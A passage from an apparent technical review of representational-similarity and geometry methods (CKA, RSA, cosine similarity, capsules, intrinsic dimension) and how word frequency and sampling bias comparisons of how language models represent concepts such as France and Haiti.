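where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. YᵀX contains the products of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, summed over the stimuli. One gets the same numerator by making a table of dot products between stimuli for each network, multiplying the two tables cell by cell and adding up the results, so CKA also compares similarity tables. It runs from 0 to 1. For A and B it is 0.20, and for A and C it is 0.45, so CKA puts the networks in the same order as RSA.

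CKA doesn't change if one rotates a network's activations or multiplies them all by the same number. It does change if one stretches a single direction. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because an index that ignored such stretching could not distinguish representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli. They also found that networks with different random starting points develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the variance along a direction carries information. CKA matched corresponding layers in such networks where earlier indexes failed. But because it is sensitive to variance, it gives prominent features more weight.

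### Networks that look alike but compute different things

The extra weight on prominent features explains an odd result in *Representation biases*, the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and two colleagues. They used RSA to compare a network that had learned both the easy and the hard feature with networks that had learned only one. The network that had learned both looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one.

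A simplified calculation gives the same pattern for CKA. Suppose the first network's activations consist of two independent numbers, one for the easy feature with a variance of 10 and one for the hard feature with a variance of 1, which is about the ratio in the experiment. The CKA between this network and one that contains only the easy feature is 0.995, compared with 0.10 for one that contains only the hard feature. Researchers would normally take a score of 0.995 as a sign that two networks do the same thing, even though the second network here lacks one of the first network's two features.

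Networks that had learned only the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another. In another comparison, networks that computed several hard features looked more similar to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs than to other networks with exactly the same tasks. Networks A, B and C show how this can happen. Measuring dissimilarity by the angle between activations instead of the distance between them gave much the same results.

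The problem extends beyond the networks that ordinary training produces. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. For an input x, the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden activations to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. They proved that, without further constraints, a network can perform a given task perfectly with almost any similarity table. To illustrate this, they arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They similarly changed a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while its answers stayed the same on the entire training set.

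Braun and colleagues also found conditions under which the table is informative. If the network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, only one similarity table is possible, and the training data determine it. The same is true if the network minimises the combined size of its hidden activations and output weights. Solutions of this second kind are the most robust to random errors in the weights. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not limit the network to one table. Training methods often favour small weights, which may be why trained networks tend not to look arbitrary. An investigator would still have to show that a particular model has such a solution before relying on RSA.

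A very high similarity score may still be good evidence that two systems perform about equally well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that the probability of two systems performing almost equally well approached 1 as its measure of representational similarity approached 1. However, systems with low representational similarity often performed equally well too.

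To compare France and Haiti, someone could build one table from a set of sentences about France and another from the same sentences with Haiti in place of France, then correlate the two tables. A high correlation would mean that the model arranges the two sets of sentences similarly. A low correlation would not show which country the model represents in more detail, because RSA and CKA give the same score whichever country comes first.

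### Activations that hide the computation

Networks A and B at least store their intermediate steps in a readable form. *Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption as an example of a system that does not. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which the key holder can decrypt to get the result of the same step on the original data.

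A toy version needs only arithmetic. Choose a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encrypted 1 might be 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another might be 1 + 10 + 1,212 = 1,223. To decrypt a number, divide it by 101 and see whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainders here are 7 and 11, both odd, so both numbers stand for 1. Their sum is 1,937, with a remainder of 18, which is even and so stands for 0. That is the correct parity of two ones. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 873,222, with a remainder of 77, which stands for 1, as it should for "both are 1". With these two operations one can build any logical calculation, as long as the small even numbers don't accumulate until they spill over 101. (Real schemes use much larger numbers and have to control this build-up.)

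A machine that adds four such numbers computes the parity of four inputs, the hard feature from the first experiment. But changing an input from 0 to 1 changes its encrypted number by only 1, while the random multiple of 101 can change it by hundreds, so the feature explains almost none of the variance. A linear probe would not find it. Someone with the activations but not the key could easily conclude that the machine was storing noise.

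Nobody in this debate claims that neural networks encrypt their activations. *Representation biases* notes that computing this way is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggests that such practical constraints may push learned systems towards simpler formats. But the example shows that the lack of a visible pattern does not, in general, imply the lack of a representation.

### Whether unequal variance is a bias

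Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that "bias" may be the wrong word for the difference in variance between easy and hard features, because the difference has causes in the computation and consequences for behaviour. A network has to compute the two features differently, and it takes a larger push to change its answer about the easy one. In another experiment, they trained new classifiers on the activations of a finished network, using a label that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

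They are sympathetic to this and reply that the bias is in the conclusions people draw. Many analyses treat variance as a proxy for importance, and anyone who does so here will underestimate the hard feature, whatever the effect is called. The reply seems right for questions about detail, which prominence does not measure. But prominence is relevant to predicting which features a new classifier is likely to pick up.

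Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. The network in the first experiment has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its 64-unit last hidden layer can affect its answers. Rescaling all the layer's directions to the same variance would make the many that don't affect the output outweigh those that do.

Interventions help to separate how prominent a feature is from how much it matters to the model. But investigators usually choose what to intervene on by looking for strong patterns in the activations, so they may confirm that a prominent feature matters and never test a less prominent one. Sparse autoencoders may also miss less prominent features, because they are trained to reduce squared error, and high-variance features contribute most to it.

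### Variance and importance in language models

These experiments used small networks trained on artificial data with independent features. Lampinen and colleagues note that their transformers classified short sequences, whereas a language model's activations depend much more on context. Their experiments show that prominence can be a poor guide to what a network computes, but not how poor a guide it is in a large language model, or for which concepts.

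In the preprint *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) tested the connection between variance and importance in six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Like Lampinen and colleagues, he began with a case where he knew the answer. He used a random network to spread two or four known numbers over many dimensions, and his method counted them correctly. For a task that needed only two of the four numbers, the method counted three.

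In the smallest version of GPT-2, two directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer. Quemy pushed activations by the same distance in different directions and measured the change in the model's predictions for the next token. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed the predictions by 0.12 nats (a unit of information) on average, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. The first experiment gave a similar result on a small scale, since the more prominent feature needed the larger push.

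When he kept only the 32 directions with the most variance, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a preprint from a company that works on AI compression, reports a larger effect in the middle layers of GPT-2. Keeping only eight directions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

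Part of the damage comes from keeping so few directions of any kind, so these increases are weaker evidence against variance than they look. When Quemy chose 32 directions by their effect on the output instead, perplexity still rose to 236. All six models needed between 70% and 90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, two other families of open models, keeping the directions with the most variance even gave slightly lower perplexity than keeping those chosen by effect, with 276 against 285 in the smallest Pythia and 183 against 189 in the smaller Qwen2.5. How poorly choosing by variance works therefore depends on the model and probably on the layer, since the larger Qwen2.5 model has almost all its variance in one direction in the middle layer but not at the end.

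Both preprints measure how well a model predicts text in general. Few sentences mention Haiti, so a direction that matters little for the average token could still encode most of what a model represents about Haiti.

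## How far a concept's activations spread and how distinct they are

An alternative to measuring variance over ordinary text is to collect activations only for Haiti and other countries, then measure how widely Haiti's activations spread and how distinct they are from those of the other countries. Most studies of this kind use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths.

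### Country names in BERT

The most direct early attempt was *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, in which Zhou and colleagues proposed three criteria for how well a model represents a set of things such as countries. For consistency, every name should take the same number of tokens. For distinctiveness, every country should be equally distinct from the others. For recognisability, the model should be able to produce each name when it is the right answer.

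BERT fell short on all three. It has a single token for 134 of the 193 country names and splits the others, so "Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra". A name's frequency in the training text explained 38% of the variance in its number of tokens.

To measure distinctiveness, Zhou and colleagues used only the 134 single-token names and averaged BERT's last four layers. Pairs of names from the rarest tenth had an average similarity of 0.610, compared with 0.582 for pairs from the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59.

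The contrast between France and Haiti is much starker than the general pattern, in which frequency explained only 8% of the variance in a country's average similarity to other countries. Counting similarities above a fixed threshold can also turn a small shift in the average into a large difference.

One paper tested how well BERT recognises 134 countries by hiding each country's name in 100 Wikipedia sentences and having BERT fill it in. BERT was right 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% for rarely mentioned ones. The paper's text describes these groups by frequency, but its table gives the same two figures for the richest and poorest quarters of countries by GDP. Frequency and GDP have a correlation of 0.82. When given "The poorest country in the world is", BERT predicted China, India and Brazil.

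Part of this gap may arise because many sentences would fit several countries, and a model is then most likely to be right if it predicts a common one. When Zhou and colleagues trained BERT further on sentences about 20 countries, its accuracy on those countries rose from 32% to 45%, but the share of its predictions that named them also rose, from 18% to 44%.

More training text did not remove the gap. Multilingual BERT, which also learned from Wikipedia in 104 other languages, scored 29% for the richest quarter and 15% for the poorest. RoBERTa, which had over 160 gigabytes more text, scored 39% and 14%. All three are small models that fill in hidden words, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

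### Why frequent words have larger clouds

The same researchers had already measured the size of activation clouds in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021). They enclosed ten activations of each word in the smallest possible sphere. Unlike the manifold radius, this sphere's radius doesn't depend on which other concepts are compared. Across 500 words, it grew with the word's frequency in the training text (correlation 0.63).

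North American countries had the largest spheres. The average radius was 15% smaller for African countries, and also for Central American and Caribbean ones. The difference was still 13% when the researchers put all the names into identical sentences, so more varied writing about some countries doesn't fully explain it.

Words whose activations spread more widely were not easier to identify. The researchers trained classifiers to tell which of 1,000 words an activation came from, with one training example per word. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in the training text and 40% for words that occurred over 10 million times. Frequent words can therefore have low cosine similarity to other words and still be hard to recognise.

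Frequent words have larger clouds partly because they have more meanings. In a later sample of about 1,250 words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in radius, the number of dictionary senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%, so most of the variance that either explains is shared. Some country names also have other common uses, so the 2021 study excluded Chad, Jordan, Mali, Georgia and Guinea.

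Another reason is that activations for frequent words seem to contain more information about the sentence. In an appendix to the 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues placed 500 words in the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to tell which sentence an activation came from. The classifier was wrong 4.5% of the time for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in the training text, and less than 0.07% of the time for words with more than 100,000. This is some evidence of greater detail, but the test doesn't measure whether activations contain more information about the concept itself, such as facts about France.

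A standard way to test whether one cloud is wider than another is to pool their points, divide them at random into two new groups many times, and check whether the real difference in spread is unusually large. But if the France and Haiti clouds point in different directions, each random group contains points from both and looks wider than either cloud. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) showed that this makes the test find differences that don't exist. Ehara's solution is to reflect one cloud so that its average direction matches the other's, which leaves all distances within the cloud unchanged. This reduced false positives by 32.5%.

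### How frequency distorts cosine similarity

The size of a cloud also affects how distinct it appears. Suppose the centres of the France and Germany clouds have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and so do the centres of the Haiti and Jamaica clouds. Individual activations scatter around these centres in unrelated directions. If scatter accounts for 25% of the average squared length in the France and Germany clouds, a France activation and a Germany activation will typically have a similarity of about 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If scatter accounts for only 10% in the Haiti and Jamaica clouds, the typical similarity is about 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, only Haiti and Jamaica count as similar, although the centres are equally close in both pairs.

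In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) made a related geometric argument and compared BERT with human judgement. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences containing the same word, which experts had labelled by whether the word meant the same thing in both. For the most frequent words, the experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, compared with 25% when using cosine similarity with the threshold that worked best on the training examples. The effect of frequency remained after they controlled for the number of senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences.

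This distortion would make France look more distinct than it is, which matches the direction of the result for country names. To control for context, the country study placed every country name in the same 20 sentences, such as "I live in" followed by the name. Frequency still explained 9% of the variance in average similarity, but the effect was less than half as large. Average similarity fell by 0.0027 for each unit of log frequency, compared with 0.0061 in ordinary sentences. The control also can't rule out distortion by frequency, because identical test sentences don't undo the effect of unequal training on the geometry.

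Frequency can affect distances even when there is no meaning to represent. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia and used the shuffled text to train three older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Both the similarity and the straight-line distance between two words still depended on their frequencies. Frequent words were more similar to one another in these methods, the opposite of the pattern in BERT. A frequency correction that works for one kind of model could therefore worsen the distortion in another.

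Comparing the centres of clouds removes the effect of scatter in the France and Germany example, provided each centre comes from enough activations. *From Stories to Features* (2026) shows one way to check this. It describes directions for 1,036 concepts, such as warmth versus coldness, built from stories about each pole. The researchers split the stories in half, built each direction once from each half and used the disagreement between the two versions to estimate the noise. In all three models tested, the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

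The centres of two concepts can still be close together even when the distinction matters to people. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compared pairs of concepts in BERT-large and in GPT-OSS-20B, a much newer model. In both models, the centres for computer science and Shakespeare were clearly separated, but those for hate speech and other speech were not.

### Names that take several tokens

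When a model splits a name into several tokens, investigators have to choose an activation to represent the name, and they commonly average the activations of all its tokens. The average of equally long vectors that point in different directions is shorter than each of them. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 10 has a length of 7.1, and the average of four has a length of 5. In the country study, the correlation between a name's number of tokens and the length of its averaged vector was −0.92. When Zhou and colleagues used only the first token, the correlation was +0.22.

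The choice also changed which names looked distinct:

| How the study represented split names | Average similarity among split names | Average similarity among single-token names |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.668 | 0.628 |
| First token only | 0.589 | 0.625 |

Averaging activations over a name's tokens makes split names seem less distinct than single-token names, while using only the first token makes them seem more distinct. Since rare names are more likely to be split, switching methods could reverse a conclusion about rich and poor countries.

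Using the first token is also riskier in most current language models than in BERT. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, so its activation at "inter" differs between "intermission" and "interwar". Most current models process text from left to right, so their activation at "inter" can't depend on the rest of the word.

### Fitting a capsule to each concept

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple shape, called a capsule, to a concept's cloud of activations, whereas the methods described so far reduce the cloud to one number. A capsule has a direction (the axis), an angular spread (the span) and a range of lengths (the norm band). The axis is the direction of the average activation after every activation is rescaled to length 1. The span is the largest value of 1 − cos θ in the sample, where θ is the angle between an activation and the axis. The norm band runs from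 the length of the shortest activation to that of the longest. The capsule contains every point within both the span and the band.

Tang and colleagues fitted about 260,000 capsules to visual and textual concepts at different layers of several models. Each capsule was fitted to 50 examples of a concept and contained, on average, 94.3% of 50 new ones. They treat this as a test of whether the region generalises, but almost any cloud of activations would pass. If 51 activations come from the same source, the last one has a 1 in 51 chance of having the widest angle, and the same chance of being the shortest or of being the longest. The expected share inside the capsule is therefore about 1 − 3/51, or 94.1%. For the norm band alone, the expected share is 1 − 2/51, or 96.1%, and the measured share was 96.2%.

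The span depends on the most extreme activation, so it tends to grow with the sample size, as does the radius of the smallest enclosing sphere. An investigator with 1,000 sentences about France and 50 about Haiti would probably find a wider capsule for France even if the model treated the two countries identically.

A more informative test is whether examples of other concepts fall outside the capsule. Tang and colleagues took equal numbers of examples and non-examples of a concept and calculated what share of those inside the capsule were examples, so chance is 0.5. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average share was 0.786 for lexical concepts (groups of occurrences of the same or related words) and 0.566 for categories of meaning labelled by people. For visual concepts in various image models, it was between 0.50 and 0.55. At a score of 0.786, about 26 of every 100 non-examples fall inside the capsule,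 compared with about 92 at a score of 0.507.

The examples of a lexical concept share a word or a few related words, while those of a visual concept are whole images in which the named object typically fills about 30% of the frame. The scores therefore do not show that models represent words more distinctly than objects. The lexical scores also fell in later layers, much as BERT's capacity did when the word was visible.

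A ball separates concepts almost as well as a capsule, with an average score of 0.568 compared with 0.583. But the capsule keeps angle and length separate, so a change in one doesn't look like a change in the other. Plotting how many activations fall within each angle can also reveal structure that the span doesn't show. For the concept "stripes" in an image model, the plot showed two separate clusters.

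Tang and colleagues also tracked capsules during training. When they trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, the average span in its final block shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28, while the spans in earlier blocks grew. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, most concepts barely changed, but the span for "minute" in one late layer fell from 0.711 to 0.594, or from about 73 to 66 degrees. Like capacity, the span can't show whether the lost variation was useful detail.

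### How context moves different concepts

A concept's activations form a cloud whose shape depends on how context changes the activation of the same word. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied these changes in 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They first collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 concepts and used CKA to compare the arrangement of each concept's 100 activations across models. At corresponding depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models. The main features of a concept's cloud are therefore similar across models, although CKA can miss differences in less prominent features.

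They then placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five prompts that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral prompt from the activation in each of the other five. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in these differences.

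More concrete words tended to move in directions closer to the average for all words, while abstract words moved in more varied directions. The correlation between concreteness and deviation from that average ranged from −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models reported in detail. A comparison between "horse" and "honesty" could therefore reflect this general difference, even if the model represented both in equal detail.

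Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Frequency may be involved again, because Hu and colleagues measured closeness of meaning by cosine similarity in word2vec, one of the older methods that Valentini and colleagues found to be sensitive to frequency.

### Which differences the model responds to

Two activations for France can be far apart and still have nearly the same effect on the model. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) tested this in two language models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, by replacing one activation with another and measuring the effect. Averaged over layers, no measure of distance within the cloud of a concept's activations had a rank correlation above 0.28 with that effect. A distance that follows the curve of the cloud did worse than plain cosine. A comparison based on the directions that raise or lower the scores of possible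 output words had correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. Much of the variation in a wide cloud may therefore have little effect on later layers.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied sensitivity during training instead. At each stage, they trained a linear probe for a concept, such as part of speech, and identified the directions the probe used. They then calculated the gradient of the loss, which indicates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's prediction error, and measured how much of this gradient lay along the probe's directions.

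Suppose the probe uses 10 directions in a layer of 2,000 dimensions. Ten random directions would contain 0.5% of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's directions contain 4%, eight times as much, its score is log₂ 8 = 3. The researchers repeat the calculation for a control probe that learns a random label for each word. If the control probe's directions contain 1%, its score is log₂ 2 = 1. The Concept Energy is the difference between the two scores, 3 − 1 = 2.

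Wang and colleagues followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 stages in the training of two Pythia models. Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the probe improved most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This suggests that training often acts on a concept's directions before a probe can detect the concept well. But the order depends on how the change in Concept Energy is dated. The point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated came before the probe's improvement for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

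## How many dimensions a concept's activations occupy

The width of a cloud of activations doesn't show how many directions it spreads in. France's activations might scatter far along a single line, from texts about sport to texts about politics, while Haiti's scatter less far but in twenty unrelated directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points. A thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even when coiled, because one number, the distance along the thread, identifies any point on it. Some researchers treat intrinsic dimension as a measure of complexity or richness, so it could help compare France with Haiti. However, the estimates depend heavily on how an investigator collects the activations, and researchers dispute whether they measure dimension at all.

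### Counting directions of variance

One approach starts from variance. An investigator finds the cloud's principal components and the variance along each of them, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio, which Sorscher and colleagues used in their theory of few-shot learning, is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio equals the number of directions only if they all have the same variance. In the invented activation from the first section, the France-or-Haiti number has a variance of 100 and ten other numbers have a variance of 1 each, so the ratio is 110²/10,010, or about 1.2. The ten low-variance numbers hardly affect the ratio, although each encodes a separate fact.

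The participation ratio can also exceed the intrinsic dimension, because it counts only straight directions. Suppose a model placed its activations for dates on a closed loop, with each position determined by the day of the year. The intrinsic dimension would be 1. The participation ratio would be 2 if the loop were a flat circle, and 10 if it wound evenly through ten dimensions.

### Estimating dimension from distances

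Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points, so they work even when the points lie on a curved shape. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions. In a high-dimensional cloud, a slightly larger radius therefore contains many more neighbours, so the distances to successive neighbours are nearly equal.

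The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, turns this into a formula. If Tᵢ is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d = 1 / [average of log(Tₖ/Tᵢ) over i = 1, …, k − 1]

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm is 0.79 and the estimate is 1.3. Evenly spaced distances like these are typical of a line. Distances of about 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 are more typical of a surface and give an estimate of 2.5. A single point with four neighbours gives only a rough estimate, so researchers combine the estimates from all points in the cloud.

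TwoNN is a simpler version that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. It estimates the dimension as 1 divided by the average of log(T₂/T₁) over all points, where T₁ and T₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It needs points to be evenly spread only within a very small region, but noise at short distances affects it strongly.

The generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE) compares more distant neighbours, usually the k-th with the one half as far down the list. Since the k-th neighbour encloses twice as many points, the ratio of the two distances should be about 2 to the power 1/d, which gives

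d ≈ log 2 / log(Tₖ/Tₖ⸝₂)

If a point's 64th neighbour is at a distance of 10 and its 128th is at 10.7, the dimension is about 10. The full method finds the dimension d that makes the distance ratios at all points most probable. A larger k gives an estimate at a larger scale because it includes more of the cloud.

When the scale k is small, the estimate may reflect noise, and when k is large, it may be wrong because the cloud of activations curves. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, follow the recommended practice of trying many scales and choosing one at which the estimate hardly changes. They compared the 16th neighbour with the 32nd for the largest Pythia model they tested, and the 128th with the 256th for the two smaller ones. Two published dimensions may therefore describe neighbourhoods of quite different sizes,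 even for models in the same family.

### Known shapes and sample size

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested the estimators on balls of various known dimensions, each filled with 5,000 random points. MLE and TwoNN both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours in MLE didn't remove the error. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more dimensions made little difference, so the error depends on the ball's dimension rather than the number of coordinates.

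The main difficulty is that estimating the dimension of a high-dimensional shape takes an enormous number of points. If 5,000 random points fill a ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is typically about 0.014 away from it in two dimensions and about 0.84 away in 50. In 50 dimensions, most points lie very close to the edge, where much of the surrounding neighbourhood is empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the dimension implies. Getting a point within 0.1 of the centre takes roughly 10 to the power d points in d dimensions, which is 100 in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

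An investigator with 10,000 sentences about France and 500 about Haiti would probably estimate a higher dimension for France even if the two clouds of activations had the same shape. Using 500 sentences for each would make the comparison fairer, although both estimates could still be far too low. If France's true dimension is higher, its estimate will also fall further short, so a real difference could look small.

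Estimates can also be too high. A thread with a little fuzz on it looks many-dimensional at distances shorter than the fuzz. A tightly coiled thread can look two- or three-dimensional at distances longer than the gap between coils. The result also depends on how the estimates from individual points are combined. For MLE, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, describe averaging the estimates directly or averaging their inverses and then inverting the result. Even with ideal data, direct averaging overestimates the dimension by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), which doubles it when k is 3 and adds 6% when k is 20. Averaging the inverses removes almost all of this error.

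Estimates of the number of dimensions can be too high or too low, so no single correction can fix them all, especially when nobody knows how noisy or how curved a language model's clouds of activations are.

### Dimension across layers and sentence types

Joshi and colleagues estimated dimension in 28 open language models as the models answered multiple-choice questions, using the activation at the last token of each question, where the model has to choose an answer. Dimension was low in the early layers, rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was clearest in the output that one component of each layer adds to the running sum of activations. The dimension of the running sum itself changed more gradually. In most models, dimension peaked near the layer where converting the activations into word predictions first gave a confident answer. The rise and fall were steeper when the prompt included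 more worked examples.

Joshi and colleagues interpret this as the model first elaborating the input, then narrowing down to a decision. If they are right, a model whose activations have a low dimension near the output may still have represented a good deal about France in its middle layers, then discarded whatever the answer didn't require.

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They wrote pairs of English sentences that differ in complexity but share most or all of their words, and applied TwoNN to the last token's activations in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

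| Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex type had the higher dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting | From around the middle-layer peak onwards |
| The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | Mostly before the peak |
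| The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | In most layers, by a small amount |

(The last example is complex because either the friend or the mother could have given birth.) After the peak, the second difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest this happened because the simpler sentence of that pair ends inside a nested clause, where they also measured it.

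An independent test supports the first result. The researchers removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often for sentences with nested clauses than for those joined by "and". In four of the six models, the effect was especially clear around the peak. The other two contrasts showed no such difference.

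Because the paired sentences are so similar, these differences are unlikely to come from vocabulary. Comparisons between unpaired sets are less reliable because, as Baroni and colleagues point out, dimension largely followed the length of the input. It was highest for 100-word passages of ordinary text, lower for 18-word sentences and lowest for the two sets with sentences of about 8 and 13 words. They also suspect that the ambiguous sentences had a relatively low dimension because that set was smaller. To compare France with Haiti, one would want the same number of sentences for each, and sentences of the same length.

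The ambiguous sentences may occupy more dimensions because the model keeps two interpretations open, in which case the extra dimensions reflect uncertainty rather than knowledge. Consistent with this, a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues found that a model's false answers occupied more dimensions than its correct ones (cited in Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026, *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*). A model that was unsure about Haiti might therefore have a higher-dimensional cloud of activations for Haiti than for France.

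### "Feature richness" and the brain

Cheng and colleagues go furthest in equating dimension with richness. They define the "feature richness" of a layer as its dimension and use it to explain why the middle layers of language models predict human brain activity better than the last layers do.

The researchers used brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. For every layer of six language models and three speech models, they fitted a linear map from its activations to the brain activity and tested it on new recordings. They estimated each layer's dimension separately, from 10,000 short excerpts of general text or speech.

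Layers with a higher dimension generally predicted brain activity better. Across all layers and models, the rank correlation between dimension and prediction accuracy was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. The correlation for the scans was positive in eight of the nine models and −0.14 in the ninth, a small speech model. Dimension was a better guide to this accuracy than how well the layer predicted the next word. In the largest Pythia model, dimension and accuracy also rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.96 for the scans.

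To test whether high dimension alone is enough to predict the scans, Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and passed it through random functions that could produce any number of dimensions. Prediction improved with dimension, but the correlation with the scans levelled off at about 0.04, even above 150 dimensions. The best layers of the trained models reached correlations above 0.1 with fewer dimensions.

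Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features and does not itself cause the match with the brain. This is reasonable, but it also means that dimension alone can't establish richness, since a representation that encodes nothing about language can have a higher dimension than one that encodes a lot. They also retrained the small speech model to predict the scans, which increased both its dimension and the information about meaning that a probe could find, so the two may often increase together in learned representations.

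The layer whose activations have the highest dimension isn't always the one that best matches brain activity. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of photographs. They used the models' activations to predict activity in the visual areas of eight people who had looked at the same photographs in a scanner. In the two models that predicted best, accuracy peaked just after the last high-dimensional phase. When the researchers compared similarity tables instead, the match with an area that responds to places peaked later still, near the final layers.

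All these scores describe a layer's response to a broad sample of text. Cheng and colleagues call dimension a "coarse-grained, dataset-level measure" that doesn't identify what the dimensions represent. A middle layer could have a high dimension on general text and still represent Haiti crudely.

### Nouns, prepositions and the number of different words

Comparing categories of words gets closer to comparing concepts. Domenichelli and colleagues (2026), cited by Osman and colleagues, found that open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, occupy more dimensions than closed-class words, such as prepositions and articles. This would make sense if dimension measured richness, since nouns have much more varied meanings than prepositions. But a sample of nouns also contains many more different words, and Domenichelli and colleagues did not control for that.

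Osman and colleagues compared the dimension of noun and preposition activations in Qwen3-8B, an open model. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a target word in the fourth sentence and recorded the activation at that word. They then estimated the dimension from 10,000 samples of each class, using GRIDE with k = 128, which compares the 64th neighbour with the 128th. In natural samples, which contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer. When the samples were matched to have 25 different words of each class and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

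The explanation is that a model's activations for the same word tend to cluster together. Suppose a sample has N activations, divided equally among n different words, so that each word has m = N/n of them. A given activation then has at most m − 1 neighbours that belong to the same word. If k is smaller than m, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares can come from that word's cluster, and the estimate describes how the word's activations vary with context. Once k reaches m, the more distant neighbour has to be a different word. This happens when

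N/n = k, or n = N/k

For 10,000 samples and k = 128, the transition begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 different words. It ends at about 156, when the 64th neighbour must also come from a different word. From then on, the estimate describes how different words are arranged relative to one another. With m samples per word, the share of neighbours that belong to other words is at least 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero if that is negative.

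| Different words | Samples per word | Minimum share of neighbours from other words | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0% | Variation within each word |
| 43 | 233 | 0% | Mostly variation within each word |
| 78 | 128 | 1% | Start of the transition |
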